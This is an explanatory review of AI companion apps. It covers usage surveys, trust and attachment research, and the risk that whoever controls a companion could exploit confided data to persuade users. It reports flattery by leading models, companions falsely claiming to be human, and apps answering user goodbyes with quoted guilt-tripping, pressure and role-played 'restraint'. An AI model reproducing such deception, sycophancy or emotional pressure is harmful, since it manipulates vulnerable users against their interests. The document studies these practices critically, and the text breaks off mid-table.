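# How AI companions could exploit trust and private data to persuade people

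## What AI companions are and why people worry about who controls them

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company markets, or that a person uses, as a friend, a romantic partner or a confidant. The user types or speaks to it, and it answers using a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce fitting replies. Companies often give the chatbot a character with a name, a manner of speaking and sometimes a face or a voice. Many also give it a memory, made up of stored notes on past conversations that it reads in later ones. If a user mentions on Monday that their mother is sick, the chatbot can ask on Thursday how she is. Before any conversation starts, the operator gives the model a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally never sees.

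*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) uses the term "AI companion" for any AI system that provides companionship to a person, whether or not its designer intended it to. This broad definition is useful because much companionship now takes place in products that weren't built for it.

The best-known dedicated apps are Replika, Character.AI and Xiaoice, a Chinese service that Microsoft started. Replika gives each user a companion to name and shape. Character.AI users instead browse characters that other people have made, from romantic partners to therapists, or write their own by setting a name, a personality and guidelines for behaviour, as *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains. E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy* puts Character.AI's audience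 at roughly 20 million people a month.

Other companies place characters inside larger products. xAI added companions to its Grok app, including a flirtatious character that steers towards sexually explicit role-play, and Meta's internal rules for its chatbots at one point allowed "romantic or sensual" exchanges with children, according to Knox and colleagues. The toy company Curio sells stuffed animals that talk to children as young as three. People also come to confide in general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that they bought or downloaded for homework and office work. This is probably the most common way people come to use AI as a companion.

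### How many people use them

Estimates of how many American adults use AI companions range from 4% to 35%, probably mostly because surveys word the question differently. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center. In it, 4% said they use chatbots "for companionship" and 10% said they use them for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five said they use them for emotional support.

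Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts the share much higher, at 27% of adult internet users. It counts anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes: amusement, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, company when lonely, talking over feelings, role-play, or romantic chat. Amusement accounts for much of that total. Two-thirds of the group had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, while 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Those who turned to one when lonely make up about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%, so the gap between the two surveys comes mostly from how they define companion use.

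A third pollster, Verasight, let respondents decide what counted as an "AI companion app." In its *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of 1,000 adults surveyed in May said they had used one at least once, and 8% called themselves frequent users. Only 3% of adults in the Pew survey use Character.AI, so many of Verasight's respondents presumably had ChatGPT or something like it in mind.

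People's stated reasons for using a chatbot are also an unreliable guide to whether they see it as a companion. When Zhang and colleagues asked 1,131 adult users of Character.AI for their main reason for using it, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. A survey that counts only people who give companionship as their main reason will miss most of these relationships.

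Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% of teenagers surveyed had used an AI companion at least once. Knox and colleagues cite the same survey's finding that 52% talked to one at least a few times a month. Common Sense Media (2025) surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, after showing them a definition that covered chatbots for personal conversation but excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions. BusinessGhana's *Hopefully not Grok's companions* notes that the definition could still include ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager uses them for personal conversation.

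Narrower questions again produce lower figures. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots, but only 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, surveyed in March. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or nearly a third of all the children. Only 5% of all the children would go to a chatbot first with such a problem, while most would choose an adult or a friend.

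A chatbot's influence depends less on whether it is called a companion than on what people confide in it and ask it about. In Elon University's group of companion users, 31% consider their chatbot a friend and 39% have told it things they would not tell other people. Eleven per cent had used it to explore who or what to vote for, which is about 3% of all adult internet users. In the past six months, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT, while 8% had used Character.AI, a dedicated companion app. Rules or studies that cover only dedicated apps therefore leave out most of these users.

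### The concern as a chain of steps

The worry about AI companions depends on four conditions all being true. First, a person comes to trust the chatbot. Second, the system receives private information, because the person volunteers it or lets the chatbot read an email account or a calendar. Third, somebody who controls the system has an aim of their own. Fourth, that controller uses the trust and the information to change what the person believes, buys or does without the person noticing.

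"Controller" here means whoever can change what a chatbot says or see what users tell it. The most obvious controller is the company that owns the app, but a business customer, a government or an intruder can also be one. So can a buyer, which has been a current concern since Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, as the law scholar Andelka Phillips notes in *The Ticker Tape*.

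Suppose a man starts talking to an AI companion every night after his divorce. Over several months he mentions his debts, his bad sleep and his quarrel with his doctor. A supplement seller pays the app's owner to have the companion recommend its products. One evening, while he is talking about his daughter's visit, the companion brings up a product that "a lot of people who don't get on with their doctor" have found helpful. To him it sounds like a tip from someone who knows him, which makes it harder to recognize as advertising than an ad on a web page.

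The chain can break at any point. Many users never trust their companion. In Elon University's survey, 53% of companion users say that it is not a friend, and many of them describe it as a tool. A controller may want only the monthly subscription fee, or attempts to influence users may have little effect. But distrust does not reliably stop users from disclosing private information. In the same group, 39% have told a chatbot something they would tell nobody else, while only 31% have a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations stay private.

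Chatbot developers noticed early that people confide in automated agents. *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, written for MIT Technology Review by a developer from the chatbot company Cognea, described users of fairly simple agents who volunteered their hopes, details of their love lives and even passwords. They also talked to the agents for longer than they talked to human staff doing the same job. It made little difference whether the company had designed the agent as a companion, a personal banker or a fitness coach.

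### Barnes's argument of 2021

*Risks from AI persuasion*, by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021), is one of the most careful statements of this concern. It appeared a year before ChatGPT, and Barnes credited many of its ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman. She started from the view that campaigns and advertising do not seem to persuade people very well. She found no clear example of an easy way to change many people's minds, and she gave an evolutionary reason to expect none. Ancestors whom any stranger could talk into anything would have fared badly, so people should be hard to persuade in short encounters with those they have no reason to trust.

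People spend a lot of time with their friends and partners and trust them. Barnes thought these people probably had a much larger effect on a person's views than strangers did, though she conceded that good data were hard to find. Campaigns can't use this kind of influence because no party or brand can afford to pay people to spend hundreds of attentive hours with each voter or customer. A chatbot can put in those hours for very little money. On this view, AI could change opinions on a large scale without superhuman skill at argument, by supplying personal attention that used to be scarce.

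To make the claim testable, she described what a "moderately competent" companion bot would achieve. Developers create a persona for one particular person, who may talk to it as much or as little as they like. After some months, there is about a one in two chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to continue. By then the bot sways their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and the opinions it conveys are "fully controllable". This control makes the bot different from a spouse, because a stranger can set its opinions and change them a week later, whereas married people have years to learn what their spouse's opinions are and where they come from.

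She also described a parallel test for assistants. The bot earns the user's trust by being right about everyday matters that the user can check. Then, again with a probability of about one half, the user also relies on it for matters they can't check and lets it filter the news. Many people confide in general assistants, so one product may well combine the two routes.

Barnes also explained why developers could train for persuasion fairly easily. They can pay people to talk to a model and ask them afterward what they think. She calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. Teaching a model to explain things correctly costs more because experts have to check the explanations.

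Much of the post explains her doubts. Political canvassing in the United States seemed to have small effects, if any. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning in either direction between 2011 and 2017. When propaganda studies found an effect, it was usually one or two percentage points of vote share, though exposure was often slight, such as a few minutes of television a week. Asking people their opinion right after a conversation is a poor way to tell whether a change will last or affect what they do. She suspected that similar alarms in the past, such as those over social media, had mostly been wrong. She gave a 30% chance that a companion bot of this sort would become possible early enough to matter (at least a year before AI systems capable of long-range strategic planning), and called her figures "very made-up numbers". She thought the whole threat was perhaps a tenth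 as large as that of AI systems not acting as their makers intended.

Five years later, adoption lies somewhere between the futures she sketched. In her pessimistic scenario for about now, nearly all teenagers have tried a romantic chatbot and 30% of young single people talk to one regularly. In her optimistic scenario, perhaps 5% of the population uses romantic chatbots, with some embarrassment. Teenage use seems closer to the pessimistic scenario, since 72% have tried a companion of some kind, while romantic chat among adults seems closer to the optimistic one, at 9% of Elon University's 27%, or between 2% and 3% of adult internet users.

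However, the number of people who use AI companions is weak evidence of how much the companions influence them, and the case for that influence relies too heavily on comparing them to a partner. Couples tend to agree with each other partly because people choose partners who already agree with them, so the resemblance overstates how much one has changed the other. A partner also shares a home, friends and the consequences of decisions, which no chatbot does. One reader who replied to Barnes's post thought even her moderate test was more extreme than anything likely within five years, and added that AI could make ordinary propaganda and censorship cheaper and more effective without companions. Researchers have since begun to measure influence instead of relying on the comparison, including in an eight-week field experiment.

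### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Some influence is welcome, such as good advice from a friend. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits a person's biases and weaknesses or misrepresents the facts.

Imagine Dana asks her AI companion about a city vote on a new tram line. It replies, "I'd vote yes. The tram would take twenty minutes off your trip to work and cost each household about $60 a year. Both figures are in the council's plan." If the figures are right, this is persuasion. Dana can look them up, decide that $60 is too much and vote no.

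Now suppose the companion replies, "You told me how alone you felt after the move. The people voting no have never cared about anyone like you. I do." This is manipulation because it exploits her loneliness instead of telling her anything about the tram. The companion knows she is lonely only because she confided in it.

A deceptive reply would be, "I grew up next to a tram line and loved it, and the council has promised that nobody's taxes will go up." The companion had no childhood, and the council made no such promise. Knox and colleagues define deception as being led to believe a falsehood through another's wilful misrepresentation. It is debatable whether a language model can act wilfully, but the company that writes the character's instructions certainly can.

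AI companions that claim to be human are easy to find. In early November 2026 Phillips asked characters on several companion apps whether they were human. One on the app Nastia replied that it was, "fully flesh and blood". Another on the same app said it was not quite human, and the chatbot Pi said plainly that it was an AI. A claim to be human might fool a lonely user who asks in earnest, but it is unlikely to fool someone who has chosen to chat with Oscar Wilde on Character.AI.

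Lying to influence someone is a form of manipulation, so the categories overlap. Honest reasons can also serve a hidden purpose. Suppose the tram's builder pays the app's owner, and the companion brings up the tram while Dana is complaining about her commute. Every figure it gives may be correct, but she still doesn't know she is hearing a paid message. Researchers call persuasion overt when a chatbot openly argues for a position, and covert when it steers the user during a conversation about something else. A companion has far more chances to persuade covertly than a stranger does, because most of its conversations are about other things.

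### How researchers measure influence

A survey alone can't show whether an AI companion changes people's minds. For example, Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. The organisation points out that AI use might make children lonelier, lonely children might seek out AI, or something else might cause both.

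A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning volunteers to groups at random. Half might spend a week with a companion that favours the tram, and the other half with one that never mentions it. Random assignment spreads people who are lonely, talkative or already convinced about evenly across both groups. If the first group ends the week clearly keener on the tram, and the groups are large enough to rule out luck, the companion's talk is the likely cause.

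Researchers often give the result in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 44% of one group support the tram and 40% of the other do, the effect is four percentage points, even though support is 10% higher in relative terms. Small effects can still matter. In an election with ten million voters, one percentage point of the vote is 100,000 votes.

Other trials ask people to rate their agreement on a scale, say from 0 to 100. A five-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing how much answers normally vary. The standard deviation measures this variation as, roughly, the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. When answers form a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation is 25, a five-point shift is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the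 exact middle of the group past about 8% of the others. Since the figure is an average, everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot while most did not move at all. The second pattern is a real possibility with companions, because attachment varies so much from user to user.

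## How people come to trust a chatbot

Trust in a chatbot can mean at least four things. A woman who talks to an AI companion may like it because it is funny. She may be emotionally attached to it, so that she wants to keep in touch and misses it when the app is down. She may trust its competence because she thinks it knows a lot about mortgages. And she may believe it when it tells her that she should fix her interest rate for five years.

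People can like a chatbot, feel attached to it, or believe what it says without doing the other two. They enjoy comedians they would never ask for financial advice, and they follow a satnav they feel nothing for. Someone who controls a chatbot and wants to change a user's mind needs the user to believe it, so a study that finds only liking or attachment doesn't show whether the most important condition is met.

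### Reacting to a machine as if to a person

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed that they were unhappy with their mother, ELIZA might ask them to say more about their family. It did not understand what users typed. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room.

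In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University ran experiments on people's social responses to computers. In one, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked the questions than when they answered on a different one, as if to spare its feelings. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of behaviour "mindless" because people apply the habits of human conversation without deciding to and without believing that the machine is human. The paper adds that desktop computers may now be too ordinary to trigger it.

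A chatbot provides many more cues for these habits than a desktop computer did, because it talks fluently and often has a name and a character. According to a theory that Hwang and colleagues summarise, people see human qualities in a thing more readily when they need to deal with it effectively and when they lack close ties to other people. Media researchers had already described "parasocial" relationships, in which viewers feel they know a television presenter who has never heard of them. Unlike the presenter, an AI companion responds to what the user says.

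### An attentive listener at any hour

A chatbot is available at any hour, costs little or nothing, and doesn't get tired of hearing about the same problem, so users don't have to worry about being a burden. Human friendships also have natural endings, such as when someone moves to another city. Knox and colleagues list the absence of such endings among the traits of AI companions that could do harm.

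Attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their carers, predicts that people become attached to someone they experience as safe and reliable. They try to stay close to that person, feel distress when separated, turn to them for comfort under stress, and draw enough security from them to get on with the rest of life. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that users of AI companions show all four signs, as HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* reports. Part of the evidence is a study of only 14 Replika users, some of whom built the chatbot into their lunch breaks and bedtimes. In another study, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anybody except a family member, while users of a general assistant ranked it below the people they knew. That comparison can't show that the app caused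 the closeness, since people who want a close companion are the ones who download Replika.

Constant attention may matter more than a human appearance. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI about how they saw their companions, including how humanlike, intelligent and safe they seemed. When the researchers considered all these perceptions together, only agency, meaning an apparent ability to think, plan, remember and recognise emotions, consistently predicted whether users felt they had a relationship with the companion. If this is right, a text assistant with no face or flirtatious voice can attract the same feelings, provided it responds well enough.

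### Telling it more

People usually grow close to each other through self-disclosure, which means telling someone personal things about oneself. Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, describes how this happens. Two people begin with safe subjects, then gradually cover more topics (breadth) and share more intimate things about each topic (depth). Each disclosure shows trust and invites another in return. If one person admits to a drinking problem and the other responds kindly, the next admission is easier.

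With a chatbot, only the user's side of this exchange is real, because the chatbot has no drinking problem to admit and loses nothing if the user repeats what it said. But a developer can have it produce the same signals, including invented confessions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that did this deliberately, comparing friendlier and colder versions of one chatbot. The friendlier versions disclosed more and more about "themselves" and claimed experiences they had never had.

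The invented confessions did little to make people more willing to confide. Participants' agreement that they felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, far above their scores for reliance on the chatbot or sadness at parting from it. The friendlier versions scored only 2.5 points higher than the colder ones, while talking about personal matters instead of politics added 6.7 points. Most of the willingness therefore came from the users, and a company doesn't need to make people attached to its chatbot before they will tell it private things.

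Hwang and colleagues tested whether disclosure comes before or after the feeling of a relationship. Their survey data better fit a model in which the feeling came first and engagement and disclosure followed. About half of the statistical links disappeared when they reversed the order. Still, a survey that asks everything at once is weak evidence about what came first, and the feeling and disclosure probably reinforce each other.

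### Being remembered

Memory should speed this up, because a friend who remembers the name of your dog seems to care about you. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a trial at Google DeepMind to test whether a chatbot's memory has the same effect. They randomly assigned adults recruited online to three groups. The control group's chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory group's chatbot received a summary of all the earlier conversations. The third group's chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations but received a profile of the person, which another model had written from a questionnaire about their life, habits and personality. All participants had filled in this questionnaire, which typically took 26 minutes.

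For five days in a row, participants talked to the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on set topics such as boundaries or how they show affection. The researchers analysed data from the 992 people who finished, who had 4,960 conversations in total.

Closeness to the chatbot grew by about 0.19 standard deviations with each session in all three groups alike. Over the five days, closeness averaged 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile, differences far too small to distinguish from chance. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose at a similar pace, again regardless of group. The researchers scaled these effects by the variation left after allowing for stable differences between people, which makes them look larger than an ordinary standard deviation would. Participants noticed the personalisation, since both personalised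 groups rated their chatbot as knowing much more about them, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot.

Personalisation did change some of what people did:

- **Disclosure.** All groups said that their conversations became more intimate, at the same rate. But when the researchers counted personal disclosures in the transcripts, the count rose faster in the memory group. It averaged 3.34 there against 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.
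- **Taking advice.** After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the control group. Their willingness then rose, and the profile group caught up most clearly.
- **Accepting suggestions.** In a final task on unusual uses for a household object, the memory group accepted more of the chatbot's plausible ideas than the control group did, though no more of its impossible ones.
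- **Asking other people.** After the five days, participants in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable than before about asking other people for advice. The profile group did not show this drop with friends or experts, though only the result for experts was statistically firm.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people resisted advice on the first day because a stranger who already knows about you seems presumptuous. This can explain the resistance in the profile group but not in the memory group, whose chatbot knew nothing about its users on the first day. Both chatbots had the same written instructions on how to personalise, so the wording of those instructions is a more likely cause.

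The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the growth in closeness could partly reflect people getting used to the daily sessions and questions. The researchers also saw the model escalate the emotion in some conversations during a two-day pilot with 119 people, and they then instructed the models in all three groups not to. A company that earns money from long, intense conversations has less reason to give that instruction. The trial therefore measured the effect of memory in a fairly restrained chatbot, and the effect may be larger in one that plays on feelings.

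Other trials suggest that people can feel known without being remembered. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot with memory. These participants rated its recall at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other half, but memory had no effect on how likeable or engaging they found the chatbot, and it moved them only three points towards seeing it as a friend. Among the chatbots without memory, the friendlier versions even seemed to remember more. Memory may therefore matter more to a controller as a record of what the user has said than as a source of affection.

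In these trials, researchers assigned a chatbot and a topic to ordinary adult volunteers who hadn't gone looking for a companion, and some closeness developed within days. Public debate, by contrast, usually assumes a lonely user who deliberately seeks comfort from a dedicated app, as Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out.

### Agreement and flattery

AI researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user "sycophancy". It comes partly from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a language model behaves. In a common method, people score the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that scored well. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains that people tend to prefer replies that support what they already think, so the model learns to validate them. Users then come back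 to the chatbot that agrees with them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on requests for advice and found that the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum's users had ruled against the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

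In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people each described a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. Those who got agreement came away more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise. Across this experiment and one with imaginary quarrels, trust in the chatbot's ability was 6 to 8% higher among those it agreed with, trust in its integrity was 6 to 9% higher, and the wish to use it again was 13% higher. Some participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "honest".

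Part of this gap may exist because people marked down the chatbot that criticised them. The experiment had no neutral version to rule this out, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include one. People first said they wanted understanding and praise much more from those close to them than from AI, but had no clear preference about where they got practical information. After a single conversation, participants rated a flattering chatbot about the same as a neutral one for information, but well above it for understanding and praise, the support they had preferred to get from people close to them.

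The researchers then ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom talked to a chatbot about personal matters every other day. People felt increasingly understood by both the flattering and the neutral version, although neither remembered earlier chats, and the feeling grew faster with the flattering one. By the end, people with the flattering version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They also stated stronger intentions to act on its advice. In a separate test, 500 people tried unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

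People come to trust a chatbot partly because of the ordinary wish to hear that they are right. But a chatbot that only agrees can't lead anyone to a new opinion, so someone who wants to use that trust to influence people must have the chatbot contradict them at some point. Whether the trust then makes them easier to persuade is a separate question.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows most clearly how liking and attachment develop over time. The researchers varied a chatbot's warmth by changing the language model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. The researchers trained an extra list, called a steering vector, on thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one distant. Adding the vector to the numbers at one layer makes friendly replies more likely,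 and subtracting it makes distant replies more likely. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. It was harder for users to talk the model out of its manner than it is when the manner is set by a written instruction.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions, with or without memory, and to either personal topics or debates about government policy. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

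After the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because the novelty of the friendlier versions had worn off and partly because people had come to find the colder ones more engaging. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage.

Participants grew more attached to the chatbot over the month, even as they felt less understood by it. Each week they rated their agreement with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 2 points a week and was 6 points higher with the friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when the trial was about to end, so some people may have been sorry to lose a pleasant paid routine. That can't explain the gap between friendlier and colder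 versions, because everybody had the same routine. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once.

Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial models on the same scale. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, and newer models tended to be warmer. By this measure, companies were moving towards the setting that creates the most attachment, whether or not they intended to.

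### Feelings that carry over to another chatbot

Hwang and colleagues tested whether attachment depends entirely on one particular character by giving Replika and Character.AI users a new chatbot with no name, face or backstory. If it does, a controller would have to build attachment from scratch with every new product. They invited survey respondents who had shared records of long-term use, and 110 of them talked to the new bot in the first weekly session. By the fourth, 84 remained.

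How people felt about their own companion strongly predicted how they felt about the new bot on all 22 of the researchers' measures. In the first week, people already rated the two similarly on many measures. In the second week, the new bot disappointed them, and the gap widened on 16 measures. From the third week on, ratings of the new bot moved back towards those of people's own companions. But people remained much less likely to call the new bot irreplaceable, and less likely to say that losing it would trouble them.

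Hwang and colleagues describe the new bot as generic and not designed for companionship, but its system prompt began "You are an AI companion", and from the second session on, it had access to earlier chats. The study had no control group, so there are other possible explanations for the results. Some people give high ratings to everything, and those who disliked the bot may have dropped out, which would make the remaining ratings appear to recover. The safest reading is that some of users' apparent bond with one chatbot is a readiness to bond with any chatbot. That would make it easier for a new app to win over people who already have a companion.

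### What the studies measured

These studies are easy to misread as measuring one thing called trust. The table shows which of its parts each one covered.

| Study | Liking | Attachment | Trust in competence | Willingness to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Friendly, kind, pleasant | Closeness, but not distress at separation | Competence, usefulness | Stated advice uptake; suggestions accepted in a task |
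| Kirk and colleagues | Likeable, engaging | Sadness at parting, saying goodbye | Helpfulness | Only whether people said they had used its information or advice |
| Hwang and colleagues | Comfort, as if with a friend | Attachment, irreplaceability, distress at loss | Perceived intelligence | Not measured |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Mood after chats, choice of chatbot | Feeling understood, which is only a part of it | Helpfulness | Intention to act on advice |
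| Cheng and colleagues | Wish to return | Not measured over time | Trust in ability | How right people thought they were after the reply |

A chatbot's warmth and its agreement with users seem to affect different parts of trust. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a friendlier manner raised liking and attachment but not helpfulness. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, agreement raised trust in the chatbot's ability, but a warm, humanlike style had no clear effect of its own. The trial doesn't fully separate warmth from agreement, because the steering vector that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Still, the results suggest that people can enjoy a chatbot's company without overrating its advice.

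People can also change their beliefs without much trust in a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people a reply to an imaginary quarrel and told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement changed their view of the quarrel just as much. Feelings of friendship may not be the main reason people believe a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people changed their answers to general knowledge questions more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent. Seeing it as intelligent predicted the change better than seeing it as conscious.

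### Whether the trust is deserved

Relying on a chatbot can be reasonable. People in distress often face long waits for therapy, and Dohnány and colleagues note that some users report greater happiness, insight without judgement and fewer suicidal thoughts. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) cites early research by De Freitas and colleagues in which some users said AI companions made them less lonely and improved their mood. People also reject some of what chatbots tell them. Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants rarely adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

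The month-long trial is a more rigorous test of the benefits, because Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires to measure loneliness, social ties, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing before and after. Friendlier versions of the chatbot did no better than colder ones on any of these measures. They put people in a slightly better mood right after a chat, but this effect also shrank over the month. People who discussed personal problems ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated government policy. However, they were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the conversations probably didn't harm or help them.

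Both findings can be true, because a chat can relieve loneliness for an evening without making a person less lonely a month later. It is also possible that companions help very lonely people, but that the benefit doesn't show up in a sample of ordinary adults, most of whom aren't very lonely. A trial of ten minutes a day with a general model can't rule that out.

The evidence on dependence is also mixed. Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell over the month. In 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. Some people would show this pattern by chance because ratings vary for many reasons, so comparing people who got different versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who got a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about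 one more person showed the pattern. When the friendlier version also discussed personal matters, as a companion would, it was one more for every 11. This pattern is not addiction, which involves continuing despite serious harm.

Reliance on a chatbot may also change how people see their friends. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants became less comfortable asking people for advice, which is consistent with this, but five days of thinking about their difficult relationships might have caused that drop even without AI.

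The strongest signs of dependence come from heavy users. De Freitas distinguishes secure attachment, which can be good for people, from a dysfunctional kind that may arise when a companion becomes unreliable, for instance after an abrupt update. AIBM cites research that documented something like withdrawal symptoms when a companion service shut down. Some apps also try to make users feel guilty about leaving a conversation. Dohnány and colleagues point to two studies from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, mainly because of a small group of very isolated participants. Isolation may have led these people to the chatbot rather than resulted from it, but in either case the people who rely on a chatbot most seem to have the fewest friends to ask for a second opinion.

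## How companion apps use attachment to keep people talking

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas points out that a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which tempts any company that earns money from engagement to delay them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2026) examined how companion apps respond to these goodbyes. The study is the best evidence so far that these apps exploit a social bond.

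The researchers first counted how often people say goodbye. On Flourish, a wellbeing companion app, 11.5% of 20,810 conversations contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "ttyl". The share was 11.8% in an earlier week-long study and 23.2% on Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did, so the people who say goodbye are often the most involved users.

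### How the apps answered a goodbye

The researchers then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies from each. A language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The 1,200 farewells were therefore simulated, although press coverage often calls them "real farewells". The replies came from the real apps. Two of the researchers sorted them into six kinds of manipulation and agreed almost every time.

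| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Mentions a new selfie and asks if the user wants to see it | 16% |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm", followed by "No, you're not going" | 13% |
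| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on with the previous subject | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%, while Flourish had none.

Tangermann's early coverage, *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You*, gave a higher overall figure of 43%, which appears to come from an earlier draft. The later version gives 37.4%, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. Excluding Chai as well would give 43%, which may explain the earlier figure. Including all six apps would give 31%.

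Some of these replies are fairly innocent. A friend might well say "You're leaving already?" after four messages, and the audit didn't include human conversations for comparison. Replies that beg or restrain the user are harder to excuse. A stricter definition of manipulation that counted only those would cover at most 129 of the 1,000 replies, or about 13%.

### What the replies did to people

To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told participants to send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. The researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye. An "End Conversation" button appeared, and participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

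In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app, ending in one of the same five replies or a flat "Okay. That's all for now". They then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the averages from both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
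| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
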